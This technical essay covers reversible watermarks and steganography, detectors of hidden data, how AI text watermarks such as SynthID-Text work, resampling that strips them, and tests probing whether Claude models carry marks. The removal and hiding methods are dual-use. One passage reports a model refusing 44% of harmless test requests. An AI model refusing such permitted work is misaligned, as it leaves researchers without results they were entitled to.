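File size alone can show that exact restoration cannot be relied on, whatever the marking method. Suppose that a photograph of one million pixels has an entropy of 4 million bits and a website saves the marked version as a 200-kilobyte JPEG, which contains 1.6 million bits. No decoder can reliably recover the 4 million bits of carrier from that file. The argument is weaker for carriers with low entropy, such as simple drawings, because restoring them takes fewer bits.

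Sumszyk and Steinberg point out that exact restoration is impossible for carriers whose values vary continuously, since specifying such a value exactly would take infinitely many bits. They study a less demanding goal, in which the decoder recovers the payload and the exact marked copy but not the carrier. This is enough for someone who only wants to pass on a clean copy of the marked file. With a fair-coin carrier, 10% of symbols changed by the encoder and 1% flipped by noise, it allows a payload of about 388 bits per 1,000 symbols, whereas recovering the carrier under the same conditions is impossible.

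### Reversal, secrecy and detection

The counting argument also affects whether an exactly reversible mark can be perfectly secure, meaning that the marked files follow exactly the same distribution as the carriers. Such a mark is the hardest to notice, because no statistical test on the files alone can tell the two apart. Wang and Moulin use the term in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, where steganography means hiding data so that nobody notices it is there.

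The derivation below shows that it cannot if the key-holder must be able to detect it. The derivation uses standard rules of entropy, but it is new and is not a theorem from the works cited here.

Let X now stand for the whole carrier, Y for the whole marked file, M for the payload and K for the key. Suppose that X, M and K are independent, and that the key-holder can recover X and M exactly from Y and K.

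1. For any given key, different combinations of X and M must lead to different files Y. The entropy of Y given the key is therefore at least the entropy of the combination: H(Y|K) ≥ H(X) + H(M).
2. Learning the key cannot increase the average uncertainty about the file: H(Y|K) ≤ H(Y).
3. If marked files follow the carrier's distribution, they also have its entropy: H(Y) = H(X).

Together these give

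H(X) + H(M) ≤ H(Y|K) ≤ H(Y) = H(X).

The two ends can only agree if H(M) = 0, which means the payload is always the same. Such a mark could still be useful to a provider who only wants to know whether a mark is present, but the inequalities in the middle must also be equalities. H(Y|K) = H(Y) means that the marked file is statistically independent of the key. A marked file together with its key is then statistically indistinguishable from an unmarked carrier together with an unrelated key, so any detector, even one that uses the key, will flag marked files as often as unmarked ones.

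A detectable mark therefore cannot be both exactly reversible and exactly distribution-preserving. A mark can have any two of these three properties. Difference expansion is reversible and detectable, but changes the distribution. A mark can be reversible and preserve the distribution if the carrier is a sequence of fair coin tosses and the mark flips each toss where a random key of the same length has a 1. The key-holder can undo the flips, and the marked carrier still looks like fair coin tosses. But it looks that way even to someone with the key, so the key-holder cannot tell whether the carrier was marked.

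The remaining combination gives up the carrier. Balado and Haughton (2014), in *Asymptotically Optimum Perfect Universal Steganography of Finite Memoryless Sources*, study marks that keep a carrier's histogram exactly the same, where the histogram is the count of each value. The only way to do this is to put the carrier's own symbols in a different order. A string of 1,000 symbols with 200 ones has about 2^717 possible orders, so the choice of order can store about 717 bits. If the payload is encrypted and the carrier's symbols were independent, the new order is no more suspicious than the old one. But the old order is gone. (A photograph with its pixels in random order would of course be very suspicious, so Balado and Haughton also limit how far the result may be from the carrier.)

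For the same kind of carrier, the reversible limit was 278 bits. The two figures add up to almost 1,000 because the schemes use different parts of the available space. Rearrangement produces strings that already occur as carriers, while the reversible encoder has to use strings that normally don't. A fair-coin carrier has no reversible capacity, but an encoder that doesn't have to be reversible can store up to 469 bits per 1,000 symbols in it by changing at most 10% of them. Wang and Moulin show that requiring perfect secrecy, which means preserving the carrier's distribution, does not lower this limit.

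### What the derivation leaves open

The result concerns an exact match between distributions, but a marked distribution can come very close to the unmarked one. If the carrier with 20% ones is a million symbols long, it has around 200,000 ones before marking, and the number normally varies by about 400 either way. A reversible payload of 100 bits requires the file's entropy to rise by 100 bits. Each additional one raises it by about 2 bits, so the limit requires only about 50 additional ones on average. Nobody could reliably detect 50 more in a single file, though the average over a thousand marked files would reveal them.

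Weaker definitions of security allow for this. Wang and Moulin describe one, due to Cachin, that only requires a measure of the distance between the two distributions to stay below a small number ε. A reversible mark can meet this standard if the payload is small enough and the carriers vary enough. The weaker standard doesn't help with the fair-coin carrier, because its entropy cannot rise.

The derivation also doesn't rule out marks that are hidden only from efficient tests. Suppose a carrier is a million-bit string that a cipher has generated from a 256-bit seed, so it looks random but has only 256 bits of entropy. An encoder that knows the seed can encrypt the seed and a payload into another million-bit string that looks just as random. The key-holder can decrypt it, read the payload and regenerate the carrier from the seed. The distributions of carriers and marked strings are very different,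 but no known practical test can distinguish them.

An outside archive is another way around the result. If a hospital stores every original scan, the mark only needs to hold a catalogue number of perhaps 40 bits. The key-holder reads the number from a mark that preserves the distribution and fetches the original from the archive. The archive then holds the carrier's entropy, which takes up no room in the marked file. A key written for each file after seeing the carrier would have the same effect, but the derivation rules this out by requiring the key to be independent of the carrier.

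Finally, there has to be a carrier, meaning an unmarked original to restore. Kuditipudi and colleagues' text marks preserve the model's output distribution, and anyone with the key can detect them. This does not contradict the result, because the marks are added as the text is generated, so there is no earlier text to restore.

### How the change shows up in practice

Practical reversible marks are much easier to find than the 50 additional ones. Difference expansion turns a difference h into 2h + b, where b is the stored bit. When b is random, this adds exactly one bit of entropy per expanded pair, as the limit requires. It also leaves a pattern, which the table illustrates with invented counts for a picture in which the encoder expands every pair.

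| Difference | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs before marking | 9,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Pairs after marking | 7,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |

Before marking, the counts of differences fall smoothly on both sides of zero. After marking, there are half as many zeros, and the counts form a staircase with two equal counts on each step. Large differences become more common. Jun Tian says the effect looks similar to mild sharpening.

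Guangsen Tian's classifier for *steganalysis*, the statistical detection of hidden data, relied on this change in the counts and was right about 99% of the time. A short payload does little to hide the mark, because the encoder has to store the location map anyway and uses nearly all of the smallest differences. In a first trial with 30 unmarked and 30 marked pictures, the classifier missed only one, a marked picture with a payload of just 0.0153 bits per pixel, or about 4,000 bits. The trial assumed the encoder had paired the pixels vertically. An investigator normally wouldn't know the pairing, so the full version runs four classifiers, one for each direction, and flags the picture if any of them does.

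Histogram shifting changes each pixel much less but produces a similar pattern. Random bits split the pixels at the chosen value roughly evenly between that value and the emptied one next to it. Newer versions shift prediction errors instead of pixel values and choose a less conspicuous value, which makes older detectors less reliable.

*An Effective Steganalysis Algorithm for Histogram-Shifting Based Reversible Data Hiding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector for these newer versions. It predicts each pixel from its four neighbours, as the encoder does, and counts how often each error occurs in the smoothest parts of the picture. It then looks for "flat ground", two neighbouring error values whose counts are within about 10% of each other. Some unmarked pictures have flat ground by chance, so the detector adds the two counts together and checks whether the result is a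 plausible original. For example, counts of 9, 4, 4, 2, 1 become 9, 8, 2, 1, which fall steadily as they should. But counts of 9, 5, 5, 2, 1 become 9, 10, 2, 1, which rise at first, so the flat ground is probably a coincidence.

The detector remains highly accurate for very small payloads. The table compares it with two general-purpose detectors, SPAM and CSR. The payload in bits is for a 512×512 picture.

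| Payload (bits per pixel) | Payload (bits) | Wang and colleagues | SPAM | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,621 | 97.67% | 92.28% | 89.52% |
| 0.008 | 2,097 | 89.48% | 89.72% | 82.88% |
| 0.006 | 1,573 | 93.35% | 88.13% | 83.47% |
| 0.004 | 1,049 | 92.07% | 84.84% | 79.32% |

The specialised detector does best at three of the four payloads. Its dip at 0.008 bits per pixel is odd, since a larger payload should be easier to find, and Wang and colleagues do not explain it. At 0.01 bits per pixel, the detector wrongly flagged 122 of 9,080 unmarked pictures (1.3%) and missed 302 of 9,080 marked ones. That false-positive rate is low enough for a laboratory test but too high for searching the internet. If one picture in a thousand had such a mark, the detector would raise about 14 false alarms for every correct find.

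Besides detecting a mark, the method can show roughly how much of the picture carries data. The encoder fills the smoothest parts first, so the flat ground disappears once the detector includes areas that the encoder did not use. From there, Wang and colleagues try to estimate where the bits are and what their values are. The accuracy of the estimates varies. For "Airplane" with 0.2 bits per pixel, the detector correctly put the used share at 51%, but for "Baboon" with the same payload, it estimated 35% when the true figure was 65%.

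Detectors also exist for other reversible methods. *Steganalysis of multilevel reversible data hiding based on histogram modification* (2011) uses the histogram of pixel differences to detect marks from a method that can embed in several levels, and to identify which level the encoder used.

### Reversible steganography

Some researchers have tried to make reversible marks harder to detect. *Emerging Applications of Reversible Data Hiding* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains why the usual methods do badly at this. A reversible encoder prefers smooth areas such as sky, where it can predict pixels accurately and store data with small changes. But a detector can predict those pixels accurately too, which makes the changes easier to spot. Ordinary steganography therefore hides data in complex areas such as foliage, where natural irregularities mask small changes, and does not try to restore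 the original pixels.

*Reversible steganography* combines the two. The encoder penalizes changes in smooth areas more than changes in complex ones, then looks for the reversible embedding with the lowest total penalty. Hou and colleagues intend it for covert storage. The owner can hide data in a picture without attracting attention, then delete the data later and recover the original picture.

The Kalker–Willems limit still applies here. In Hou and colleagues' formulation, the encoder sorts the carrier into classes by cost, and the average entropy over all classes must still rise by exactly the payload, though the encoder can choose where. Putting the increase in complex areas such as foliage makes it harder for existing detectors to find, but a better statistical model of those areas would make it easier again.

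The name also covers work with a different goal. In *On the predictability in reversible steganography*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022) use neural networks to find the most predictable pixels and store data in those first, which is the opposite of what Hou and colleagues recommend. They aim to minimize the visible change to the picture for a given payload, but a change that is small visually can still be large statistically. They embed the data with exact arithmetic because a neural network trained to do the whole job cannot guarantee perfect restoration.

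A more direct approach is to limit the change in the distribution from the start. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Computation and Critical Transitions of Rate-Distortion-Perception Functions With Wasserstein Barycenter*, design a reversible scheme that limits both the average change per pixel and the distance between the carrier's distribution and the marked one, measured as the least effort needed to reshape one into the other. At the same payload, the marked pictures scored better for visual quality than those from a traditional method. However, better visual quality does not show that the mark would escape steganalysis, and the limit on the distance between distributions can never be zero if the mark is to be both reversible and detectable.

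## Is there an original text underneath a statistical watermark?

A text mark built into generation has no carrier, meaning no existing unmarked text to which it was added. Yet "removing" the mark suggests that a particular text would be left. That text could be what the model would have written with the same random numbers but no mark, a fresh unmarked answer to the same prompt, or the text nearest to the marked one that follows the unmarked distribution. How well each candidate qualifies as the original depends on how the mark steers word choice.

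### How a language model picks a word

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT models had about 100,000 of them in 2022, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. At each step the model gives every possible next token i a score l_i, called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

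P_i = e^(l_i / τ) / Σ_j e^(l_j / τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens and τ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. A program then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

After "The weather today was cold and", the model might give "grey" a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3 and "windy" 0.2. These probabilities are the clean distribution for that step. A mark can affect which word is chosen there because several would fit, but it can do almost nothing after "2 + 2 =", where one answer is far more likely than any other.

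### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a mark that favours some tokens over others. The program feeds the last few tokens into a *pseudorandom function*, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input and key. The output selects a share γ of the vocabulary as the "green list", and the remaining tokens are "red". The program then adds a fixed boost δ to the logit of every green token. If the green tokens together have clean probability G, the marked probabilities at temperature 1 are

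P′_i = P_i e^δ / (G e^δ + 1 − G) for a green token, and
P′_i = P_i / (G e^δ + 1 − G) for a red one.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, gives the test score for s green tokens among T:

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

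The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green-token count exceeds what chance would produce. With γ = 0.5 and 200 tokens, 120 green tokens give a z-score of 2.8, which about one in 400 unmarked texts would reach. With 140 green tokens the score is 5.7, which practically never happens by chance. In the original experiments with δ = 2, the average score passed 5 after 35 tokens. That test used beam search, which compares several continuations and keeps the best-scoring ones, and therefore picks up more green tokens than ordinary sampling does.

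Green lists change the model's word probabilities even when averaged over all keys. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and exactly one of the two is green. With δ = 2, the likelier word's probability becomes 0.99 if it is green and 0.55 if it is red. The average is 0.77, so the mark makes the model's second choice more than twice as likely as it would be without the mark.

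### Aaronson's Gumbel rule

Aaronson's method, which he developed at OpenAI before the release of ChatGPT, leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the random numbers. The key and the last few tokens give each possible next token i a number r_i between 0 and 1 that looks random. The program picks the token with the largest value of

r_i^(1/P_i).

Suppose "grey" has probability 0.6 and the number 0.5, while "overcast" has probability 0.4 and the number 0.8. Then "grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and "overcast" scores 0.8^(1/0.4) = 0.57, so the program writes "overcast".

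If the r_i were truly random, this rule would pick each token with exactly its clean probability. Each −ln(r_i) / P_i can be treated as the time until an alarm with rate P_i rings. Alarms with a larger P_i tend to ring sooner, and the rule picks the one that rings first. If two alarms have rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the one with rate 0.6 rings first 60% of the time. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, write the rule equivalently as picking the token with the largest ln P_i + Z_i, where Z_i = −ln(−ln r_i) follows the Gumbel distribution, which gave the method its name.

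Winning tokens tend to have high numbers, so the detector checks for high numbers. A common score adds up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens in the text, where r is each token's number. An unmarked token adds 1 on average. A marked token adds an average of 1.5 if it was one of two equally likely options, 2.08 if it was one of four, and 1 if it was the only option, which makes it indistinguishable from an unmarked token. Aaronson reported in 2022 that a working prototype gave a reasonable signal after a few hundred tokens.

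A drawback of the method is that the model tends to give the same answer to the same question, because nothing random is left once the key and the prompt are fixed.

### SynthID-Text and its live test

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token by a knockout tournament. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, sets out the mechanism. There are m secret keys, one per round. For a candidate token x and the preceding tokens c, round ℓ uses the bit

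g_ℓ(x, c) = hash(k_ℓ, c, x) mod 2,

which is 0 or 1 and looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key k_ℓ. The program draws 2^m candidates from the clean distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each pair, a token whose bit is 1 beats a token whose bit is 0, and a fresh random choice settles ties. The winners go on to the next round, where a new key supplies new bits, until one token is left.

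A single round changes the probabilities to

P′(x) = P(x) × (1 + g(x) − q),

where q is the total clean probability of tokens whose bit is 1. If two words are equally likely and only the first has a bit of 1, then q = 0.5 and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. With another key it could be the other way round, and over all keys the average is back at 0.5 each. Further rounds apply the same formula to the result of the previous one. The detector averages the bits of the tokens in the text, which gives about 0.5 for unmarked text and more for marked text.

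When a text repeats the same few tokens, their bits repeat too, and the mark would push towards the same next word again. SynthID-Text avoids this with *repeated-context masking*, which samples without the mark when a context appears again. According to Desyatirikov, marking each context only once preserves the distribution of the whole text, averaged over keys.

SynthID-Text also has a "distortionary" mode, which, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, gives up some quality for a stronger mark. Google tested the non-distortionary mode on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google used a marked model for part of the traffic and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of the unmarked model. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled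 study, people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

These results are good evidence that users don't mind the mark. They are much weaker evidence that the mark leaves the distribution unchanged, because a model could produce different words all the time without getting worse ratings. The argument for an unchanged distribution is mathematical, and it holds only on average over keys.

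### Marks that survive repeated questions

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a mark designed so that nobody can find it without the key, even after asking the same question thousands of times. The method treats text as a string of binary digits. The program writes the opening with ordinary randomness and no mark, adding up how surprising each digit is, measured as −log₂ of its probability. The unmarked opening ends when the total is so high that the same opening will practically never occur again.

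The opening then becomes the input to a pseudorandom function, which supplies a number u_i between 0 and 1 for each later digit. The program writes a 1 if u_i is at most p_i, the model's probability of a 1 at that point, and a 0 otherwise. Two answers to the same prompt have different openings, so they use unrelated numbers. An efficient test that could distinguish these answers from unmarked ones could also distinguish the pseudorandom function from true randomness, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

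The detector isn't given the point where the opening ends, so it tries each possible end point and checks whether the later digits fit the resulting numbers. The weakness is that changing a single digit of the opening scrambles every number that depends on it. Very short or predictable answers contain too little surprise to carry a mark.

Later work has tried to combine secrecy with practicality. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme with highly varied output and a separate theoretical one that is provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions.

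### What companies use in 2026

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how the technology then spread to Anthropic, which said in August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would mark its text by default. Users would not be able to turn the mark off. Anthropic did this to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine.

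Claude's mark is a version of SynthID-Text. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed many older models. For six of those, including Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable when a customer changes the temperature or similar settings. The detector is in private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers.

According to Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, OpenAI never deployed his method, partly because it feared losing customers to a competitor. In October 2026 it introduced a different mark, textGrain, and explained its position in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. ChatGPT now marks text in the EU, and API customers anywhere can switch the mark on. OpenAI says textGrain prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the model's own. The key selects one set, and the model makes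 a fresh random choice from it, so the same prompt can still produce different answers. A setting called the entropy budget limits how much of the next token's unpredictability can come from the key.

The watermark's signal is weaker when the key's influence is limited. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. OpenAI also tested the EU's 24 official languages at the same target rate. Before any strengthening of the mark, detection ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish.

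Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than the Gumbel mark in heavily edited text. Their formulas describe very long texts and ignore constant factors, so they give only a rough estimate of the gap. In a text of 10,000 tokens where the model's most likely token has about a 90% chance at each step, the Gumbel mark should be detectable if more than about 3% of the tokens keep their mark, while textGrain needs about 10%. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute textGrain's weaker detectability to the small, fixed number of adjusted sets. A toy scheme with the same entropy budget but a different construction does better.

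The French AI company Mistral published a Gumbel-type mark in *Keyrings and TextOrca* in December 2026. The mark uses several hidden keys to keep repeated answers varied, and its detection rate is 91–95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### The same random numbers without the mark

The first candidate for an original is the text that the same random numbers would have produced if the watermark had been off. With a green list, a provider that recorded those numbers could generate this text by setting δ to 0 and running the model again with them.

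The answer depends on the order in which the software lists the tokens. To draw a token, a program can line up the tokens along a scale from 0 to 1, give each a stretch as long as its probability, and pick the one where a random number falls. Suppose that only "overcast" is green in the weather example and δ = 2. The marked probabilities are then 0.17 for "grey", 0.76 for "overcast" and 0.07 for "windy". The table shows which word a random number of 0.6 selects under two orders of these words.

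| Order on the scale | With the mark | Without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| grey, overcast, windy | overcast | overcast |
| windy, grey, overcast | overcast | grey |

Both programs sample correctly, and both write "overcast" when the mark is on, but without the mark they would have written different words from each other. The unmarked word depends on which order the program uses, which no reader could find out and which doesn't affect the probabilities. The "original" is therefore a fact about the program more than about the text.

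With the Gumbel rule, this candidate fails in a different way, because the keyed random numbers are the mark. An unmarked model that used the Gumbel rule with the same numbers would write the same text, so the "original" is the marked text, and the detector still flags it. Anthropic compares its own mark to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. Someone who knows pi can recognise the game later, but the game has no underlying dice rolls.

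In SynthID-Text, each watermarked token has many possible originals. The token is chosen by a tournament of m rounds among 2^m candidates, all drawn from the clean distribution, so an unmarked model could have written any of them at that point. With nine rounds, 512 candidates could equally be called the original token, though many of them will be the same word.

### A fresh unmarked answer

As with pictures, running the model again with the mark off produces text from the clean distribution but doesn't restore an original. If an answer involved just 50 choices between two equally likely words, the chance of getting the same answer again would be 1 in 2^50, or about one in a quadrillion. The new answer may also make a different argument or contain different mistakes.

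That is enough for someone who only wants an unmarked answer, but it doesn't help someone who has already checked, edited or quoted the marked version. OpenAI API customers can get an unmarked answer by leaving the mark off, but Claude users don't have that option.

An original does exist in one situation, when a person asks Claude to correct the grammar in a draft. Almost all the words in the result are the person's own, and the mark can be only in the corrections. The person can remove it by going back to the draft, which they presumably still have. A translation's source is also an original of a kind, but the model chose every word of the translated version, so there is no unmarked text in that language to go back to.

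### The nearest text that follows the clean distribution

The remaining candidate starts from the marked text and changes as little as possible. Suppose that the provider has the key, the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, and so can calculate both the clean probability P and the marked probability P′ of every token. It can then go through the text and keep each token with probability

min(1, P / P′).

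This always keeps a token that the mark made less likely and sometimes discards one that the mark made more likely. The program replaces a discarded token with one drawn from the *shortfall*, the set of tokens whose P is larger than their P′, each weighted by the difference.

When δ = 2, the boost multiplies the weight of every green token by e² = 7.39. If the green list holds half of the clean probability at a given step, its share rises to 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88. The total variation distance between the clean and watermarked distributions is then 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38. Each green token has P / P′ = 0.57, so the program keeps it 57% of the time. The program keeps every red token.

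| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Marked text | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Kept | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Redrawn from the shortfall | 0 | 0.38 |
| Result | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The shares are back to normal, and so is each token's probability. The provider kept the key fixed throughout, so the mark is gone even for someone who has the key.

The drawback is that the program replaces 38% of tokens, or about one every 2.6 steps. The chance that ten tokens in a row stay unchanged is less than 1%. No rule could replace fewer tokens on average at a single step, because two random tokens with different distributions must differ at least as often as the total variation distance between those distributions. Mathematicians call a rule that reaches this minimum a *maximal coupling*. A program that looked ahead might make fewer changes over a whole text. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*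 (2024) uses maximal coupling while the text is being written, with a keyed random number at each step that cancels the green-list bias on average.

After the first replacement, the arithmetic gets worse. Suppose the marked text reads "She ate an apple" and the program changes "an" to "a". The word "apple" was a sensible continuation before, but after "a" its clean probability is close to zero. The program has to compare the probability of "apple" after the *altered* text with its marked probability after the *marked* text:

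min(1, P(token | altered text) / P′(token | marked text)).

It will almost certainly discard "apple" and draw something like "pear". If it kept evaluating tokens against the old context, the result would follow neither distribution and might not be grammatical. With the right context, the text remains fluent, but each change makes further changes more likely, so the two versions may have little in common after a few sentences.

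Predictable text needs far fewer replacements. If a nearly certain token is green and the green share is 0.99, the boost raises the share only to 0.9986. The distance is 0.009, so the program replaces a token about once in 116 steps. If the nearly certain token is red, the green share rises from 0.01 to 0.07, and the program has to replace a token about once in 17 steps. A passage of computer code or a list of dates could therefore stay mostly unchanged, but such passages carry little of the mark to begin with.

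This procedure comes closest to what people normally mean by removing a mark, since it turns marked text into statistically clean text. But it doesn't recover an original. Running it twice on the same text would produce two different, equally valid results, neither of which the model had written earlier.

### Marks with nothing to restore

For a distribution-preserving mark such as the Gumbel rule or non-distortionary SynthID-Text, the clean and marked probabilities are equal when averaged over keys. Someone without the key can use only this average, so for them P / P′ is 1 for every token. The keep-or-redraw rule therefore keeps every token, and the nearest text that follows the clean distribution is the marked text itself.

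For the same reason, such a person cannot tell from one output whether there is a mark.

The result is very different for someone who holds the key. Suppose two words are equally likely, so each has a clean probability of 0.5. Once the key is fixed, the Gumbel rule always picks the same word, so that word's marked probability is 1. The total variation distance is 0.5, and the keep-or-redraw rule would replace half the tokens on average. That is more than the 38% for the green list, even though the green list distorts the model's choices when averaged over keys and the Gumbel rule does not.

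The Gumbel mark is a match between the text and a set of secret numbers. The text has no defect to repair, and it never had a carrier (an unmarked original that the mark was added to), so the earlier limit on exactly reversible marks does not apply. Rewriting half of the text breaks the match, but the result is no better a sample of the model's writing than the marked version was. If the provider instead destroyed every copy of the key, nobody could detect the mark in that text again, even though the text would be unchanged. With a green-list watermark, which biases the model's choices, the text would still be slightly distorted after the key was gone.

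### What repeated outputs reveal

The argument about a single output no longer holds when someone collects many outputs made with the same key. Suppose a user asks a model a hundred times to pick heads or tails, and an unmarked model would choose each about half the time. A single tournament round that favours heads will produce about 75 heads, while the Gumbel rule will produce the same answer all 100 times.

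A lopsided result doesn't prove that there is a mark, because the model might choose "heads" more often even without one. A better test is to change the tokens just before the choice. The mark's bias depends on those last few tokens and not on earlier text, so if there is a mark, the same last few tokens should push the model towards the same word in many different sentences.

Gloaguen and colleagues published a test based on this idea in 2025. The model has to complete a sentence such as "I ate 3333" with a random word from a list of four. The test combines ten sentence openings with nine digits and checks whether any digits shift the choice in the same direction across the openings. It detected SynthID-Text on models the researchers had marked themselves. It found no watermarks on commercial services, though no provider had said at the time that those services marked their text.

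In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried the test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. The test detected no mark in any of ten configurations. An experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, suggested a possible reason. The standard SynthID-Text software starts each answer with an empty record of previous contexts. Desyatirikov changed it to add the prompt to that record. The model copies the digits from the prompt, so the modified software treated them as a repeated context and left the mark off at the point the test measures. The test's score fell from 9 to 1, the same as for an unmarked model, although the mark was still active elsewhere. It is not known whether Claude works this way.

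Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to build the context itself. The prompt showed a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits, and the model had to write it without spaces before choosing one of four fruits. Only the last digit varied. On Fable, the share of answers naming its most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit, after adjustment for differences between the sentence openings. The share varied by 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 points on Sonnet 5, two Claude models that Anthropic did not yet list as marked.

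The test was inconclusive. Fable refused 44% of the requests, much more often for some digits than for others, which broke a rule that Desyatirikov had set in advance. Qwen3-8B, an unmarked open model, also varied by 59 points in a similar test, so even a very large shift can come from a model's own biases.

In November, after Anthropic had added Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 to its list of marked models, Desyatirikov repeated the test with the same prompts and found stronger evidence.

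| Model | Listed as marked | Variation with the last digit | Correlation with Fable's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, September | no | 12 points | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5, November | yes | 47 points | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5, September | no | 7 points | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5, November | yes | 13 points | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5, November | yes | 48 points | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5, November | yes | 39 points | 0.89 |

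The models refused none of the November requests. The change in Sonnet 5 is hard to explain as a natural preference, because the model name and prompts were the same as before and its new pattern closely followed Fable's. Shared watermark keys would produce such a match. The Haiku 4.5 results remain unexplained. Anthropic warns that its mark can fail with unusual sampling settings, but Desyatirikov used the defaults. Only Anthropic's detector could confirm that any of these answers carried a mark, and Desyatirikov had no access to it.

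If the shift does come from the watermark, Claude cannot be using a new, independent key for every request, because the preferences would then cancel out over many answers. A small pool of keys would still leave an average bias that this kind of test could find. Mistral's hidden keys may make such patterns weaker, and the construction of Christ, Gunn and Zamir would make them undetectable by any efficient test, since each answer effectively gets its own random numbers.

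## Can a mark on an AI image be both durable and exactly reversible?

A mark can be both durable and exactly reversible if a few hundred bits are enough to specify the picture. An ordinary photograph takes millions of bits, and existing methods can restore one exactly only from an undamaged file. But anyone with the right model can remake an AI picture from its prompt and random starting point. Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication*, store the prompt and starting point in the mark and use them to recover the exact picture, with the mark still in it, from a blurred or compressed copy.

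### Marks on finished pictures

Google puts a post-hoc mark on all the pictures its models generate. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which Google had by then used on over ten billion images and video frames. The system uses two neural networks. The encoder makes small changes to a finished picture, and the decoder estimates whether a picture has been through the encoder. Training distorts pictures between the two networks, so the encoder learns to make changes that survive cropping, compression and similar treatment.

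The carrier for this mark is the picture as it left the image model. To test whether the mark is visible, Google's developers compare the carrier and the marked picture side by side and try to pick out the marked one, aiming for a success rate near 50%. Neither network restores the carrier, and Gowal and colleagues describe post-hoc marks in general as inherently lossy.

Google accepted this loss mainly for practical reasons. One post-hoc system can serve every current and future image model, whereas marks built into generation may need a separate detector for each model. Google also expects to run the detector far more often than the encoder, and detection is slow if it involves running a diffusion model backwards. Gowal and colleagues add that in-generation marks may reduce the variety of a model's images, an effect that is very hard to test for.

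Some methods fall between the two kinds. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) first train a post-hoc marker that works on a model's compressed version of a picture instead of its pixels. They then train the image model, or the part of it that produces the pixels, to imitate the marker's results. After that, the model produces marked pictures directly, so no unmarked version ever exists.

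### Running a diffusion model backwards

Other in-generation marks are placed in the random numbers that a diffusion model starts from. Most of the experiments below use Stable Diffusion 2.1, which starts from a grid of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers (16,384 in total). The model typically runs for 50 steps. In each step, a neural network uses the grid and the prompt to estimate the noise in every number, and the program removes part of that noise. A second network then expands the finished grid into a 512 × 512 pixel image.

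To look for a mark, the detector compresses the picture back into a grid and runs the steps in reverse, which researchers call *inversion*. This only estimates the starting numbers, because the detector normally doesn't know the prompt and uses an empty one instead. The second network and the rounding of pixels also lose some detail.

Another error arises when the detector reverses the steps, because it has each step's result but not the number the step started from. Suppose a step subtracts a tenth of a number's square, so that 2 becomes 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. To reverse this exactly, the detector would have to add 0.4, but it needs the original 2 to work that out. If it uses 1.6 instead, it adds 0.256 and gets 1.856. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) uses a more accurate method that searches for a grid that reproduces the picture well, but it still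 leaves some error.

Inversion recovers the signs of the starting noise more reliably than its exact values. An error of 0.14 does not change the sign of 2, but it could make 0.05 negative. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.4% of the signs were wrong in unaltered images, including 1.8% that the marking program had flipped on purpose. A durable mark can tolerate this many errors, but inversion alone cannot recover the exact starting noise.

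### Three marks in the starting noise

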